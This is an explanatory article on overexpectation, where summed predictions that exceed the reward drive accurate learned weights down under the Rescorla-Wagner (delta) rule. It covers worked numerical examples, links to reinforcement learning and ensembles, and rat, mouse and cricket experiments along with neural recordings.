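# Overexpectation: how summed predictions that exceed the reward cause correct learning to be undone

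## How a summed prediction learns from one error

In overexpectation, a learner acquires several accurate predictions separately and then adds them together. If the sum exceeds the reward that arrives, and the learner uses that one shortfall to correct every prediction, each drops below its correct value. Psychologists derived the effect from a mathematical model of animal conditioning around 1970 and then looked for it in animals. Machine learning uses the same learning rule, so the effect can also occur in a program that sums its predictions.

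*Learning to predict*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, illustrates the effect with a barista. Customers A and B each regularly tip one dollar when they come in alone. One day they come in together, and the barista expects two dollars but gets one. The barista can't tell which customer's prediction was wrong, and so lowers both. The next time A comes in alone, the barista expects less than a dollar, even though A has never tipped less than that when alone.

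Adding the two predictions was reasonable, because two dollars would have been the sensible forecast if A and B had been strangers who happened to arrive at the same time. Adding assumes that neither customer's tip depends on the other's presence, which was false here. But a learner that keeps one number per customer can record that the tips are dependent only by changing those two numbers.

### The delta rule

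To put the story into arithmetic, call each customer a *predictor*: an input from which the learner forecasts something. Each predictor has a *weight*, the amount it adds to the forecast when it is present. The *reward* is whatever arrives, expressed as a number. The *learning rate*, a fraction between 0 and 1, sets how much of an error the learner corrects at once. Let $x_d$ be 1 when input $d$ is present and 0 when it is absent, let $w_d$ be its weight, $r$ the reward and $\eta$ the learning rate. The summed prediction is

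$$\hat r = \sum_d w_d x_d,$$

and after the reward arrives every weight changes by

$$\Delta w_d = \eta\, x_d\,(r - \hat r).$$

The prediction is the sum of the weights of the inputs present, and each of those weights changes by the learning rate times the difference between the reward and the prediction. The factor $x_d$ is zero for absent inputs, so their weights don't change. Engineers call this the delta rule, or the least-mean-squares rule.

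Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and customer A's weight starts at zero. The first dollar produces an error of 1 and raises the weight to 0.2. The second produces an error of 0.8 and raises it to 0.36, and the third raises it to about 0.49. Each visit closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after twenty visits the weight is close to 0.99. B's weight rises in the same way on B's own visits. Once both weights are at one, a joint visit has a forecast of two but a reward of one, so the error is −1 and each weight falls by 0.2. Further joint visits lower both weights until their sum matches the dollar. A fall in a learned weight caused by negative updates is called *unlearning*. Machine-learning engineers also use that word for removing the influence of training data from a finished model.

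Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the rule in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (1972) as a model of classical conditioning. In a classical conditioning experiment, the experimenter presents a cue, such as a tone, shortly before food or a shock, whatever the animal does, and measures how strongly the animal comes to respond to the cue. According to Siegel and Allan's *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (1996), Rescorla and Wagner first presented the model at a conference at McMaster University in May 1969, when several laboratories had results that simple pairing could not explain. One was *blocking*, which Leon Kamin discovered. After animals had learned that a light predicts the outcome, Kamin added a tone to the light. The animals learned little about the tone, although the outcome followed it every time. Kamin proposed that animals learn about an event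 only to the extent that it surprises them.

Rescorla and Wagner measured surprise as the difference between the outcome and the combined strength of all the cues present. In the notation of Rescorla's *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning* (2003), a trial with cues A and B together changes the weight of A by $\Delta V_A = k(\lambda - V_{AB})$, where $V_{AB} = V_A + V_B$. Here $V$ is the weight, $k$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the strength that the outcome can support, which corresponds to the reward. The model also treats the surroundings as a cue, as Siegel and Allan point out, so even a tone that sounds alone shares its error with the surroundings.

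The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published nearly the same equation in 1960, before psychologists did, as a way to train simple networks. Sutton and Barto (1987) acknowledge that the engineers were first in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) write that their own 1981 paper was the earliest to recognize that the two rules were nearly identical.

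The delta rule follows from trying to make the squared error $L = (r - \hat r)^2$ small. The slope of $L$ with respect to one weight is $-2x_d(r - \hat r)$. Gradient descent takes a small step against this slope, and that step is the delta rule, with the factor of 2 included in the learning rate.

The derivation also explains why the barista's correction undoes correct learning. On the joint visit, weights of 1 and 1 give a squared error of 1. The update lowers both weights to 0.8, so the forecast becomes 1.6 and the squared error for the same visit would be 0.36. The rule only reduces $L$ for the current visit, and A's long record of tipping a dollar alone does not enter into it. When A next comes in alone, the squared error is 0.04, up from zero before the joint visit.

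The delta rule is an incomplete account of how animals learn. Rescorla himself calls it "demonstrably incorrect in many ways", though still useful as a rough description. *Learning to predict* gives two examples. Repeated exposure to a cue with no outcome slows later learning about that cue, although the model's error is zero throughout and nothing should change. And if an experimenter trains A and B together and then A alone, the animal's response to B weakens, although B's weight should not change while B is absent. These failures affect what one can conclude about rats, but they matter much less for a program that was written to follow the rule.

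### Shared and separate errors

The barista marks down both customers because of a *shared error*, a single difference between the reward and the summed prediction that updates every predictor present. With *separate errors*, each predictor's error would be computed from its own output and its own target. The update for A would then be $\Delta w_A = \eta(r - w_A)$, which doesn't depend on B.

When only one predictor is present, the two rules are the same equation, so you couldn't tell which one the barista uses even after years of watching customers come in one at a time. The rules give different results for a *compound*, psychologists' term for two or more cues presented at the same time. The table shows one compound trial from two starting points, with a reward of one dollar and a learning rate of 0.2.

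| Weights before the joint visit | Shared error | Separate errors |
|---|---|---|
| A at 1, B at 1 | Error of −1 for both; both fall to 0.8 | Error of 0 for both; both stay at 1 |
| A at 1, B at 0 | Error of 0 for both; B stays at 0 | Error of 0 for A and 1 for B; B rises to 0.2 |

When both weights are 1, learning from separate errors preserves what the learner knew about each customer but leaves the sum wrong. A barista who learned this way and still added the forecasts would always expect two dollars from the pair. Learning from the shared error corrects the forecast for the pair by lowering the forecasts for A alone and B alone, which were already correct. Which rule is better depends on how the learner uses its predictions. If it never acts on the sum, the shared error makes the individual forecasts worse without any benefit.

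Kamin's blocking experiment is the case where A, a light, starts at 1 and B, an added tone, starts at 0. If each cue had its own error, Kamin's animals would have learned about the tone at the usual speed, but they did not. With a shared error, there is nothing left to learn about the tone because the light already predicts the outcome. Blocking and overexpectation therefore come from the same term in the equation, so anyone who accepts the rule's explanation of blocking must also accept its prediction of overexpectation.

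People also seem to learn from a shared error. Siegel and Allan describe a 1988 experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which participants diagnosed invented patients with either a common or a rare disease. One symptom was equally likely to indicate either disease, yet participants who saw it chose the rare one more often. A network trained by the delta rule reproduced this bias. The shared error explains it because the other symptoms were better signs of the common disease and supplied most of the prediction of that disease, leaving this symptom little to add.

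Whether the weights fall also depends on the target. In the table, the target for both predictors is the whole dollar. If the barista could instead see that each customer left fifty cents, each predictor would have a target of 0.5, and both weights would fall even if each predictor learned from its own separate error. This would be ordinary learning that each customer tipped less in company, and it wouldn't require summing the predictions.

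Cues that share an error can still change by different amounts. In *RW1972*, Navarro writes the original equations with two rate parameters in place of $\eta$, one for the cue and one for the outcome. If A's overall rate is 0.3 and B's is 0.1, an error of −1 lowers A from 1 to 0.7 and B from 1 to 0.9. With equal rates, the model requires equal changes, but Rescorla reports data from his own laboratory that suggest animals sometimes violate this. He thought this might be a serious problem for the whole family of models.

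### Rewards that arrive later

The barista's reward comes immediately. *Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. It mostly deals with rewards that come several steps later, so it needs some further terms.

The *agent* is the program that acts. Sutton and Barto's textbook informally describes a *state* as whatever information the agent has about its environment at a given moment. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, sometimes by assigning them probabilities. At each step the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and its aim is to maximize the total reward over the long run.

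A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward one step away is multiplied by $\gamma$, and a reward two steps away by $\gamma^2$. *Learning to predict* suggests interpreting $\gamma$ as an animal's chance of surviving each step, which makes $\gamma^2$ its chance of still being alive two steps from now.

A *value function* $V(s)$ predicts the total discounted reward from state $s$ onward under a given policy. A *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. A state can give no immediate reward and still have a high value because it leads to reward later.

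In the barista example, now with a discount factor of 0.9, a customer stands at the door. If the barista greets the customer, the customer comes to the counter and leaves a dollar one step later. Otherwise, the customer walks out. The state "counter" is worth 1. At the door, the Q-value of greeting is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and the Q-value of ignoring the customer is 0. A state's value depends on the policy, so "door" is worth 0.9 for a barista who always greets and 0.45 for one who greets half the time.

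Learners do not begin with these numbers. They correct their estimates with the *TD error* (TD for temporal difference), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Suppose the barista always greets, correctly values "counter" at 1, and so far values "door" at 0.5. The customer pays nothing when stepping from the door to the counter, so $\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.4$. With a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate for "door" rises to 0.58. A positive TD error means the estimate was too low, and a negative one means it was too high. The target includes an estimate, $V(s')$, whereas the delta rule's target was only the reward.

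A café has few states, but backgammon has about $10^{20}$, by Sutton and Barto's figure, which is too many for a program to store a separate value for each. A program can instead describe each state by a list of features and let the state's value be the sum of the weights of the features present. The learning rule then becomes $\Delta w_d = \eta\, x_d\, \delta$. When the discount factor is zero, only the immediate reward counts, and this is exactly the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

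### Where machine learning adds predictions

Features are therefore most like the barista's customers, because their weights are summed into one prediction and one TD error updates them all. Designers also add whole value functions together. The reward for a delivery robot might be a sum of *reward terms*, one for speed and one for smooth driving, and the program might learn a value function for each term and add the two to choose an action. Whether overexpectation can occur in the robot depends on whether each function learns from its own term or both learn from an error in the total.

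The same choice arises when several agents work as a team for a shared reward. A designer can represent the team's value as a sum with one part per agent and train all the parts on the team's error, or give each agent its own error. The choice also arises in an *ensemble*, a set of models whose outputs are combined into one prediction. The designer can train the models through one loss on their combined output, so that they share an error as A and B do, or train each model on its own loss and combine the outputs only afterwards, so that their errors are separate.

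## The arithmetic of overexpectation

The barista's loss follows from four premises:

1. Each customer's weight is accurate when that customer comes in alone.
2. The barista adds the weights of the customers who are present.
3. Together, the customers leave less than the sum of their weights.
4. One shared error updates the weight of every customer present.

The shared error is then negative, so both weights, which were accurate, become too low. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* calls it surprising that a reward can weaken its association with the cues it follows.

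### What happens if a premise is false

Joint visits lower the weights whenever their sum is too high, but this is a loss only to the extent that the weights were right. If each customer really tips fifty cents alone and the barista expects a dollar from each, the joint visits lower both weights to the correct value of 0.5. If the barista is still learning and each weight has only reached 0.7, the sum is 1.4 and both weights fall, although neither was right yet. If each weight is 0.4, the sum is 0.8 and the joint visits raise them.

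A weight can also be accurate only on average. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* describes a mouse experiment in which one group received a reward after half the presentations of each cue. If a reward counts as 1, the accurate weight for such a cue is 0.5. The summed prediction for two such cues is 1. If a reward also follows the pair half the time, each weight falls to about 0.25.

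In John Pearce's configural model, an animal learns about the whole pattern of cues present instead of adding up a separate prediction for each cue. It predicts the reward for a new pattern from the patterns it already knows, weighted by their similarity to the new one. Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025), in *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*, work through the model with a similarity of one half between a pair and each of its members. The prediction for the pair is then $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 1$. A reward of 1 leaves no error, so the predictions for the individual cues do not fall.

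Another way to combine two weights is the "noisy-or", which treats them as independent chances of producing the same event:

$$\hat r = w_A + w_B - w_A w_B.$$

Yuille (2005), in *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters*, compares this formula with plain addition. The formula suits events that either happen or don't, because the forecast can never exceed 1. Two weights of 1 combine to 1, which again leaves no error. But overexpectation can still occur. Two weights of 0.5 combine to 0.75, which is too high if the event follows the pair only half the time. A learner that corrected both weights equally would stop when each had fallen to about 0.29.

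The inputs may also overlap, and the more they have in common, the smaller the excess. *SSCC TD* describes the usual way to model this, in which each cue is a set of elements and similar cues share some of them. Suppose A consists of elements $a$ and $x$, and B of $b$ and $x$. A learner that starts from zero and sees A and B alone equally often, with a reward of 1 each time, ends with weights of about 1/3 for $a$, 1/3 for $b$ and 2/3 for $x$. If $x$ counts only once when the cues occur together, the forecast for the pair is 4/3, so the excess is 1/3, compared with 1 for two cues that share no elements. Training on the pair lowers each weight by 1/9, and the forecast for A alone falls to 7/9.

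*Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning* reports that animals responded much more to a pair of trained cues than to a single cue on the first day the pair appeared. This is consistent with animals adding the cues' predictions, but it doesn't show that the combined prediction was double that of a single cue.

The third premise is false when rewards add, as they would for two strangers. The error is then zero and both weights stay at 1. Yuille proves a general version for events that either happen or don't. If the probability of the event is the sum of the two causes' separate contributions, the shared-error rule settles, on average, at the true contributions, but it settles elsewhere if the causes combine by the noisy-or. Overexpectation therefore occurs when a learner sums its predictions but the rewards don't add. If the pair instead always leaves three dollars, more than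 the sum of their separate tips, both weights rise to 1.5 and the barista expects too much from each customer alone.

Finally, if each cue has its own error instead of a shared one, both weights stay at 1. Yuille analyses a different rule, which updates a cue's weight only when that cue occurs without the other. On average, this rule finds the right value for each cue alone, whether the causes add or combine by the noisy-or. The learner can then choose separately how to combine the weights. But it learns nothing from joint visits, so if the two customers always came in together, it would never learn about either of them.

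Experimenters cannot observe an animal's weights directly, so they must infer them from its responses. Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001) describe a rival account, the comparator hypothesis, in which the animal keeps what it learned about a cue but responds less when other cues from the same training predict the outcome well.

### Two weights of 1

Given all four premises, suppose both weights start at 1, every joint visit brings one dollar, and the learning rate is 0.1. The weights sum to 2, so the first error is −1 and each weight falls by 0.1.

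| Joint visit | Forecast before | Error | Each weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.64 | −0.64 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 1.512 | −0.512 | 0.705 |
| 10 | 1.134 | −0.134 | 0.554 |
| 20 | 1.014 | −0.014 | 0.506 |

The excess shrinks by a fifth on each visit, because each of the two weights falls by a tenth of it. The forecast approaches 1 and each weight approaches 0.5. The barista eventually predicts the pair's tip correctly, but expects fifty cents from a customer who has always left a dollar when alone.

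Single visits can repair this, but more slowly. Eleven joint visits bring both weights to within five cents of fifty cents. Raising one weight from fifty cents to within five cents of a dollar takes 22 visits by that customer alone, because only one weight is changing to reduce the error. Each customer needs 22 visits, so restoring both weights takes 44 visits, four times as many as lowering them.

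### More predictors and unequal rates

Let $k$ predictors be active on every trial, with the same learning rate $\eta$ and a constant reward $r$. Write $S$ for the sum of their weights. Each weight changes by $\eta(r - S)$, so the sum changes by $k$ times as much. If $E = S - r$ is the excess, then after one trial

$$E_{\text{new}} = E - k\eta E = (1 - k\eta)E.$$

After $n$ trials the excess is $(1-k\eta)^n$ times its starting value $E_0$. Each weight has made the same changes as the others, so each has absorbed one $k$th of the total:

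$$w_i(n) = w_i(0) - \frac{E_0}{k}\left[1 - (1-k\eta)^n\right].$$

If $k\eta$ is between 0 and 2, the excess disappears and each weight ends $E_0/k$ below where it started. (Above 2 the error grows from trial to trial, which matters for the ensembles discussed later.)

Adding predictors makes each weight fall further and faster. If $k$ weights start at 1 and the reward is 1, their sum exceeds the reward by $k-1$, and each weight ends at $1/k$. Suppose a barista has learned that ten customers each tip a dollar when they come in alone. If they come in together and share a bill, the barista expects ten dollars. If they leave one dollar in total, the error is −9. At a learning rate of 0.1, the barista's estimate for each customer would drop from a dollar to ten cents after that one visit.

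Each weight loses the same amount, whatever its size. Suppose A tips ten dollars alone, B tips one, and together they leave eight. The three-dollar excess is split equally, so A's weight falls to 8.5 and B's to −0.5. The barista now expects to lose money when B comes in alone. The documentation of pyndl, a software package that implements the Rescorla-Wagner rule, gives the general form: one update multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\, c\, c^\top$ and adds a constant term, where $c$ is the list of cues present. For two active cues, this matrix multiplies the average of the weights by $1-2\eta$ and leaves their difference unchanged. Joint training therefore cannot change how much more the barista expects from A than from B.

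When predictors have different learning rates, they lose different shares of the excess. If predictor $i$ has rate $\alpha_i$, the excess shrinks by the factor $1 - \sum_j \alpha_j$ on each trial, and predictor $i$ accounts for the fraction $\alpha_i / \sum_j \alpha_j$ of the reduction. Suppose A has a rate of 0.3 and B a rate of 0.1, both weights start at 1, and the reward is 1. The summed prediction falls from 2 to 1.6, then to 1.36, and approaches 1. A loses three-quarters of the excess and ends at 0.25, while B loses one quarter and ends at 0.75. In the psychological model, a cue's rate mostly represents how noticeable it is, so the more noticeable of two equally reliable cues should lose more.

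### Mixing single and joint visits

Training in blocks, first alone and then together, lets the joint visits push the weights all the way to 0.5. In an ordinary café the visits would be mixed. Suppose A alone, B alone and the pair turn up equally often and always leave a dollar. The learner then has three facts to fit with two weights:

$$w_A = 1, \qquad w_B = 1, \qquad w_A + w_B = 1.$$

No pair of weights satisfies all three. The best compromise in the least-squares sense makes

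$$(1-w_A)^2 + (1-w_B)^2 + (1-w_A-w_B)^2$$

as small as possible. Setting the slope for each weight to zero gives $2w_A + w_B = 2$ and $w_A + 2w_B = 2$, so both weights are 2/3. Each customer alone now leaves 1/3 more than the forecast, and the pair leaves 1/3 less. The total squared error is 1/3, compared with 1 for weights of 1 and 1/2 for weights of 0.5.

The delta rule settles around this compromise because the updates cancel there. A's solo visits raise its weight by a third of the learning rate, and joint visits lower it by the same amount, so the weight keeps fluctuating slightly. This kind of calculation works for many models besides the Rescorla-Wagner rule. *Studying associative learning without solving learning equations* (Ghirlanda, 2018) gives a method for finding the associative strengths without simulating the trials, and applies it to Pearce's configural model too.

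The compromise depends on how often the pair appears. If a fraction $p$ of all visits are joint and the rest divide equally between A and B, the same balance of updates gives

$$w_A = w_B = \frac{1+p}{1+3p}.$$

When one visit in a hundred is joint, the weights stay at about 0.98. When one in ten is joint, they are about 0.85, so the barista underpredicts each customer by 15 cents and overpredicts the pair by 69 cents. Rare joint visits barely lower the individual predictions, but the forecast for the pair stays far too high.

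Mixed training also makes the starting weights irrelevant. When only the pair appears, any two weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly, and the rule stops at the first fit it reaches, which depends on the starting weights. When single visits are mixed in, only one set of weights balances the updates. More generally, Yuille states that the average end weights are unique if the matrix describing the average update is invertible. This matrix is not invertible when all visits are joint.

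### A feature for the pair

The three facts are incompatible only because the learner has nothing in which to record that the pair is different. It needs a *conjunctive feature*, an input that is active only when a particular combination of other inputs is present. Let $w_{AB}$ be the weight of a feature that is 1 when A and B are both in the café and 0 otherwise. The equations become

$$w_A = 1, \qquad w_B = 1, \qquad w_A + w_B + w_{AB} = 1,$$

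and the weights 1, 1 and −1 satisfy them exactly. The forecast is still a sum and the error is still shared, but the learner can now represent rewards that don't add.

A learner that has the feature may still not learn to use it correctly from joint visits. If the weights start at 1, 1 and 0 and only the pair comes in, learning divides the excess of 1 equally among the three active inputs, and the weights end at 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. These sum to 1, so the error is zero and learning stops. The forecast for A alone has fallen by a third, compared with half without the feature.

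When A and B come in alone again, their weights climb back to 1, while the conjunctive weight stays at −1/3 because its feature is inactive. The forecast for the pair is now 5/3, which exceeds the reward by 2/3. A second run of joint visits lowers each of the three weights by a third of this excess, to 7/9, 7/9 and −5/9. Each further round of single and joint visits moves the conjunctive weight a third of the remaining distance to −1, so the weight that A and B each lose per round shrinks from 1/3 to 2/9 to 4/27. The weights approach the same values if single and joint visits are mixed at random.

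A higher learning rate for the conjunctive feature protects A and B more. With rates of 0.1 for each customer and 0.8 for the pair, the feature absorbs eight-tenths of the excess, and A and B fall only to 0.9.

The choice of inputs therefore matters as much as the learning rule. Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022) point out in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* that the network and the learning rule do not specify any model in this family until someone also decides what the inputs represent. But a designer can't easily provide a feature for every combination. Ten customers can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and the weight on a group's feature stays untrained until that group comes in. A network with intermediate layers can construct combinations of its inputs, but it still needs training examples that distinguish a pair from its members.

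### Blocking, overshadowing and extinction

The same equation produces several other effects in which a prediction ends up low. These effects differ in the starting weights, which cues are present, and whether the reward arrives. The table uses equal learning rates and no conjunctive feature.

| Effect | A and B at the start | Trials | Reward | First error | A and B at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
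| Overexpectation | 1 and 1 | Together | 1 | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Blocking | 1 and 0 | Together | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Overshadowing | 0 and 0 | Together | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Extinction of A | 1 and 1 | A alone | 0 | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| Extinction of the pair | 1 and 1 | Together | 0 | −2 | 0 and 0 |

In blocking, B never gains a weight, so it has none to lose. Kamin attributes this to the animal already expecting the reward. Pearce and Hall (1980) describe a second class of theories, in which the cue becomes ineffective. A theory of that kind could explain blocking without a shared error, so an animal that shows blocking need not show overexpectation.

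Pavlov used the term *overshadowing* for a weaker result, in which a cue that always appears with another cue gains less strength than it would have gained alone. In Rescorla's explanation, the two cues divide the correction between them. With equal learning rates, both weights end at 0.5, as they do in overexpectation, so you can't tell from the final weights which happened. In overshadowing, the weights rise from zero and the learner never has an accurate prediction for either cue alone, whereas in overexpectation it starts with accurate predictions for each cue alone and loses them.

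The two effects produce different final values when the cues' learning rates differ. With rates of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, overshadowing brings A to 0.75 and B to 0.25, while overexpectation leaves A at 0.25 and B at 0.75. The cue with the higher rate changes more in both cases, but the change is upward in overshadowing and downward in overexpectation.

*Extinction*, the loss of a response after the reward stops, is the easiest effect to confuse with overexpectation, because in both the first error can be −1 and the response to A weakens. *Neural correlates of two different types of extinction learning* classes overexpectation and the omission of reward as two kinds of extinction, since both create a negative error. But the lower forecast is correct in extinction, because A's reward has stopped, and mistaken in overexpectation, because A alone would still bring the full reward.

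An experiment can combine overexpectation with extinction by omitting the reward after a pair of trained cues. The error is then −2, twice the error for either cue alone, so the simple rule predicts faster extinction and final weights of zero. A learner with a conjunctive feature would divide the excess of 2 three ways, ending with weights of 1/3 for each cue and −2/3 for the conjunctive feature. It would then expect no reward from the pair but still expect a third of the reward from A alone.

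Brudan and colleagues tested such procedures on 207 students, who predicted how an imaginary creature would react to different foods. Responses to cues extinguished in pairs came back more strongly in a later test than responses to cues extinguished one at a time. The simple rule does not predict this, but the version with a conjunctive feature and Pearce's model both can. Pearce's model fitted the students' choices best. These results count against plain addition in this task, but they come from extinction, so we cannot infer from them whether the same people would show overexpectation when the reward keeps arriving.

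## Animal experiments, and whether the lost learning is erased

Rescorla reported overexpectation in animals in 1970, in *Reduction in the effectiveness of reinforcement after prior excitatory conditioning*. St. Claire-Smith and Mackintosh (1974) looked for the effect and did not find it, but Kremer reported it again in 1978. Terao, Matsumoto and colleagues found it in crickets in *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* (2022), and they note earlier findings in several species of birds and mammals, including humans.

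### Ruling out other explanations

A rat may respond less after compound trials for reasons other than learning from a shared error. It may have got used to the shock, or it may not recognize a sound it last heard as part of a pair. Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001) designed three control groups to test such explanations.

They kept 96 rats short of water, let them drink from a tube, and measured fear by how long a sound delayed their drinking. A noise, a tone and a train of clicks served in rotation as the *target*, which would be tested at the end, its *companion*, and a neutral sound. Over two days, every rat heard the target and the companion separately, six times each, always paired with a brief footshock, and the neutral sound six times without a shock. The experimenters then split the rats into four groups of 24 and gave each rat 18 more trials, all with the same shock.

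| Group | Sound before the shock on the 18 trials | Explanation that the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overexpectation | Target and companion together | |
| Control 1 | Target and neutral sound together | Rats respond less to any sound that they learned about in a pair and now hear alone |
| Control 2 | Target alone | Rats have got used to the shock |
| Control 3 | Neutral sound alone | Six pairings were too few to make the target frightening |

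In the test, the experimenters turned on the target after a rat had licked for five seconds, then timed how long the rat took to lick for five more seconds. Rats in the overexpectation group took the least time, so the target frightened them least.

The statistics are less clear-cut than that summary. The experimenters excluded 12 rats, three from each group, that had received the wrong treatment, and another that took more than a minute to complete its first five seconds of licking. Among the remaining 83, the groups differed (F(3,79) = 3.60, p < 0.02). F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if the treatments had no effect. The overexpectation group differed reliably from Controls 1 and 2, but not from Control 3 (F(1,79) = 3.21).

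Control 3 matters most for showing a fall, because those rats had no further experience with the target after the first six pairings. Some rats were slow to drink even before the target came on, which the experimenters attributed to general anxiety. After they adjusted for this, the F value for the overall difference rose to F(3,78) = 4.65 (p < 0.005), and the overexpectation group differed from every control group, with F values of 7.42, 11.72 and 7.57 for Controls 1, 2 and 3. So in this experiment the evidence of a fall from the earlier level depends on the adjustment. Blaisdell and colleagues made the same adjustment in three further experiments and found overexpectation in each.

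The number of trials is harder to fit to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Six pairings seem to have brought fear of the target close to its ceiling, yet Blaisdell and colleagues note that published experiments used at least 10 compound trials, and more often about 20, to produce overexpectation. With a single learning rate, the loss should be faster. At a rate of 0.3, six pairings raise a weight to 0.88, and three compound trials then lower it to about 0.52. But a response near its ceiling can fail to show the first part of a fall in the weight, and experimenters may have given more trials than their animals needed.

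Some losses could look like overexpectation only because of how the experimenter measures the response. Experiments with food often count how often a rat puts its head into the food cup. Suppose the target is a sound and its companion is a lever that slides into the cage before food arrives. If the rat goes to handle the lever, it will visit the cup less during the pair, even if it expects just as much food. Testing the sound without the lever removes this competition for the rat's time, which is one reason to judge overexpectation by the target alone.

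The target can also appear to have lost strength when only the control cue has changed, by gaining strength. A common control is a second trained cue, now presented together with a cue that was never followed by food. If the control cue has a weight of 1 and its never-rewarded partner has acquired a weight of −0.2, the pair predicts 0.8, so a reward of 1 raises the control cue's weight. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* reports a test of this in mice, using an entirely new partner that had no negative weight. The gap between target and control was similar with either kind of partner.

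### What animals add together

The mouse experiments mainly tested which quantity animals add up when cues are combined. The Rescorla-Wagner rule updates once per trial, so a cue's weight should depend on how often its trials end in a reward. Animals might instead learn continuously and track rewards per second. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenters trained 32 mice in two groups. In one group, the target and companion each lasted 20 seconds on average and always ended with a sucrose pellet. In the other, each cue lasted 10 seconds on average and ended with a pellet half the time. Both groups therefore received an average of one pellet per 20 seconds of each cue.

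All the mice then received the two cues together for 20 seconds on average and always got one pellet at the end. If mice add the chances of a pellet per trial, the first group expects two pellets and the second expects one, so only the first should be disappointed. If they add rates, both groups expect a pellet every 10 seconds and get one every 20, so they should be equally disappointed.

Both groups at first visited the food cup more during this pair than during a control pair with only one rewarded cue (F(1,30) = 4.44, p = 0.04). This extra responding had disappeared by the third session. After 27 compound trials, both groups responded less to the target than to the control cue (F(1,30) = 19.56, p < 0.001), and the loss was similar in both groups. Two further experiments with 64 mice, in which only half of the compound trials brought a pellet, showed the same pattern.

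This weakly favours adding rates. In the first experiment, the data were 3.2 times more probable if the groups did not differ than if the always-rewarded group lost more. In the two later experiments, the ratio was only 1.5. The experimenters never varied the rate while holding the probability fixed, which would be the direct test. In the two later experiments, trials without a pellet may have added some ordinary extinction to the loss.

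On compound trials without a pellet, the mice whose cues had always brought one searched the food cup more in the ten seconds afterwards (F(1,60) = 7.14, p = 0.01). The mice seem to have learned both the probability and the rate of reward, but only the rate governed how they responded while a cue was on. If so, the Rescorla-Wagner rule is right to sum the predictions and learn from the error, but wrong to do this trial by trial, because the mice's expectations seem to build up over time.

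### Brain activity when the reward falls short

Recordings from the brain also show a summed prediction. Iordanova, Deroche and colleagues (2016), in *Neural correlates of two different types of extinction learning in the amygdala central nucleus*, implanted electrodes in the central nucleus of the amygdala, a region that earlier work had linked to learning from missing rewards. Their rats learned that three sounds and one light each led to two sucrose pellets, while a second light led to nothing. The experimenters then presented each sound with a light:

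| Pair | Pellets expected if the rat adds | Pellets delivered |
|---|---|---|
| First sound with the rewarded light | 4 | 2 |
| Second sound with the unrewarded light | 2 | 0 |
| Third sound with the unrewarded light | 2 | 2 |

The third pair is the control because it is as new to the rat as the others but produces no prediction error. On the first day of these pairs, the experimenters recorded 87 neurons, of which 65 responded to the reward. They measured how strongly those 65 fired during the nine seconds before any pellet could arrive. In the first four of the 16 trials, the neurons fired more for the overexpectation pair than for the control pair. By the last four, they fired equally for both. For the pair that brought no pellets, firing started at the control level and fell below it.

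Firing declined in twenty-six neurons for both the overexpectation pair and the unrewarded pair, more than would occur by chance. This fits the idea that the two procedures share a mechanism. The neurons' firing followed what the rat expected, not the error itself, so the signal that corrected the expectation must have come from somewhere else. The mechanisms also do not overlap completely. Iordanova and colleagues cite studies in which disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, impaired learning from overexpectation but not learning from omitted rewards.

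The rats did not visit the food cup more during the overexpectation pair, probably because they were already visiting it so often. Their behaviour matched the recordings once the pellets had arrived, when they searched the cup more, as if looking for the missing ones. The more a rat searched on the first day, the less it responded to the target at the test four days later, and the searching accounted for 62% of the variation in the later response (r² = 0.62).

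These results come from 16 sessions in which nine rats showed the expected losses. Iordanova and colleagues separately analysed eight other sessions in which the rats did not show the losses, and found that the neurons did not show the pattern either. This supports a link between the firing and the behaviour. But a third of the sessions failed to produce the effect, so the main results describe what happens when overexpectation occurs, not how reliably it occurs.

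Adding predictions and learning from the shortfall appear to be separate steps. Brink, Lui and Corbit (2025), in *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning driven by negative prediction error*, used the drug clonidine to reduce activity in the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem structure that supplies most of the forebrain's noradrenaline. Their rats learned to press a lever for food while a light, a noise or a clicker was on. In four later sessions, the light came on together with one of the sounds, and the other sound still came on alone. A rat could earn at most one pellet per trial in these sessions. Before each one, the experimenters infused either clonidine or salt water. The analysis included nine rats in each group.

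On the first day, both groups pressed more for the pair than for the single sound, so clonidine did not stop them from adding the two predictions. By the fourth day, their responses to the pair and the single sound had converged. The next day, without any drug, the salt-water group pressed less for the sound from the pair than for the other sound, but the clonidine group did not. The drug appears to have blocked the lasting correction.

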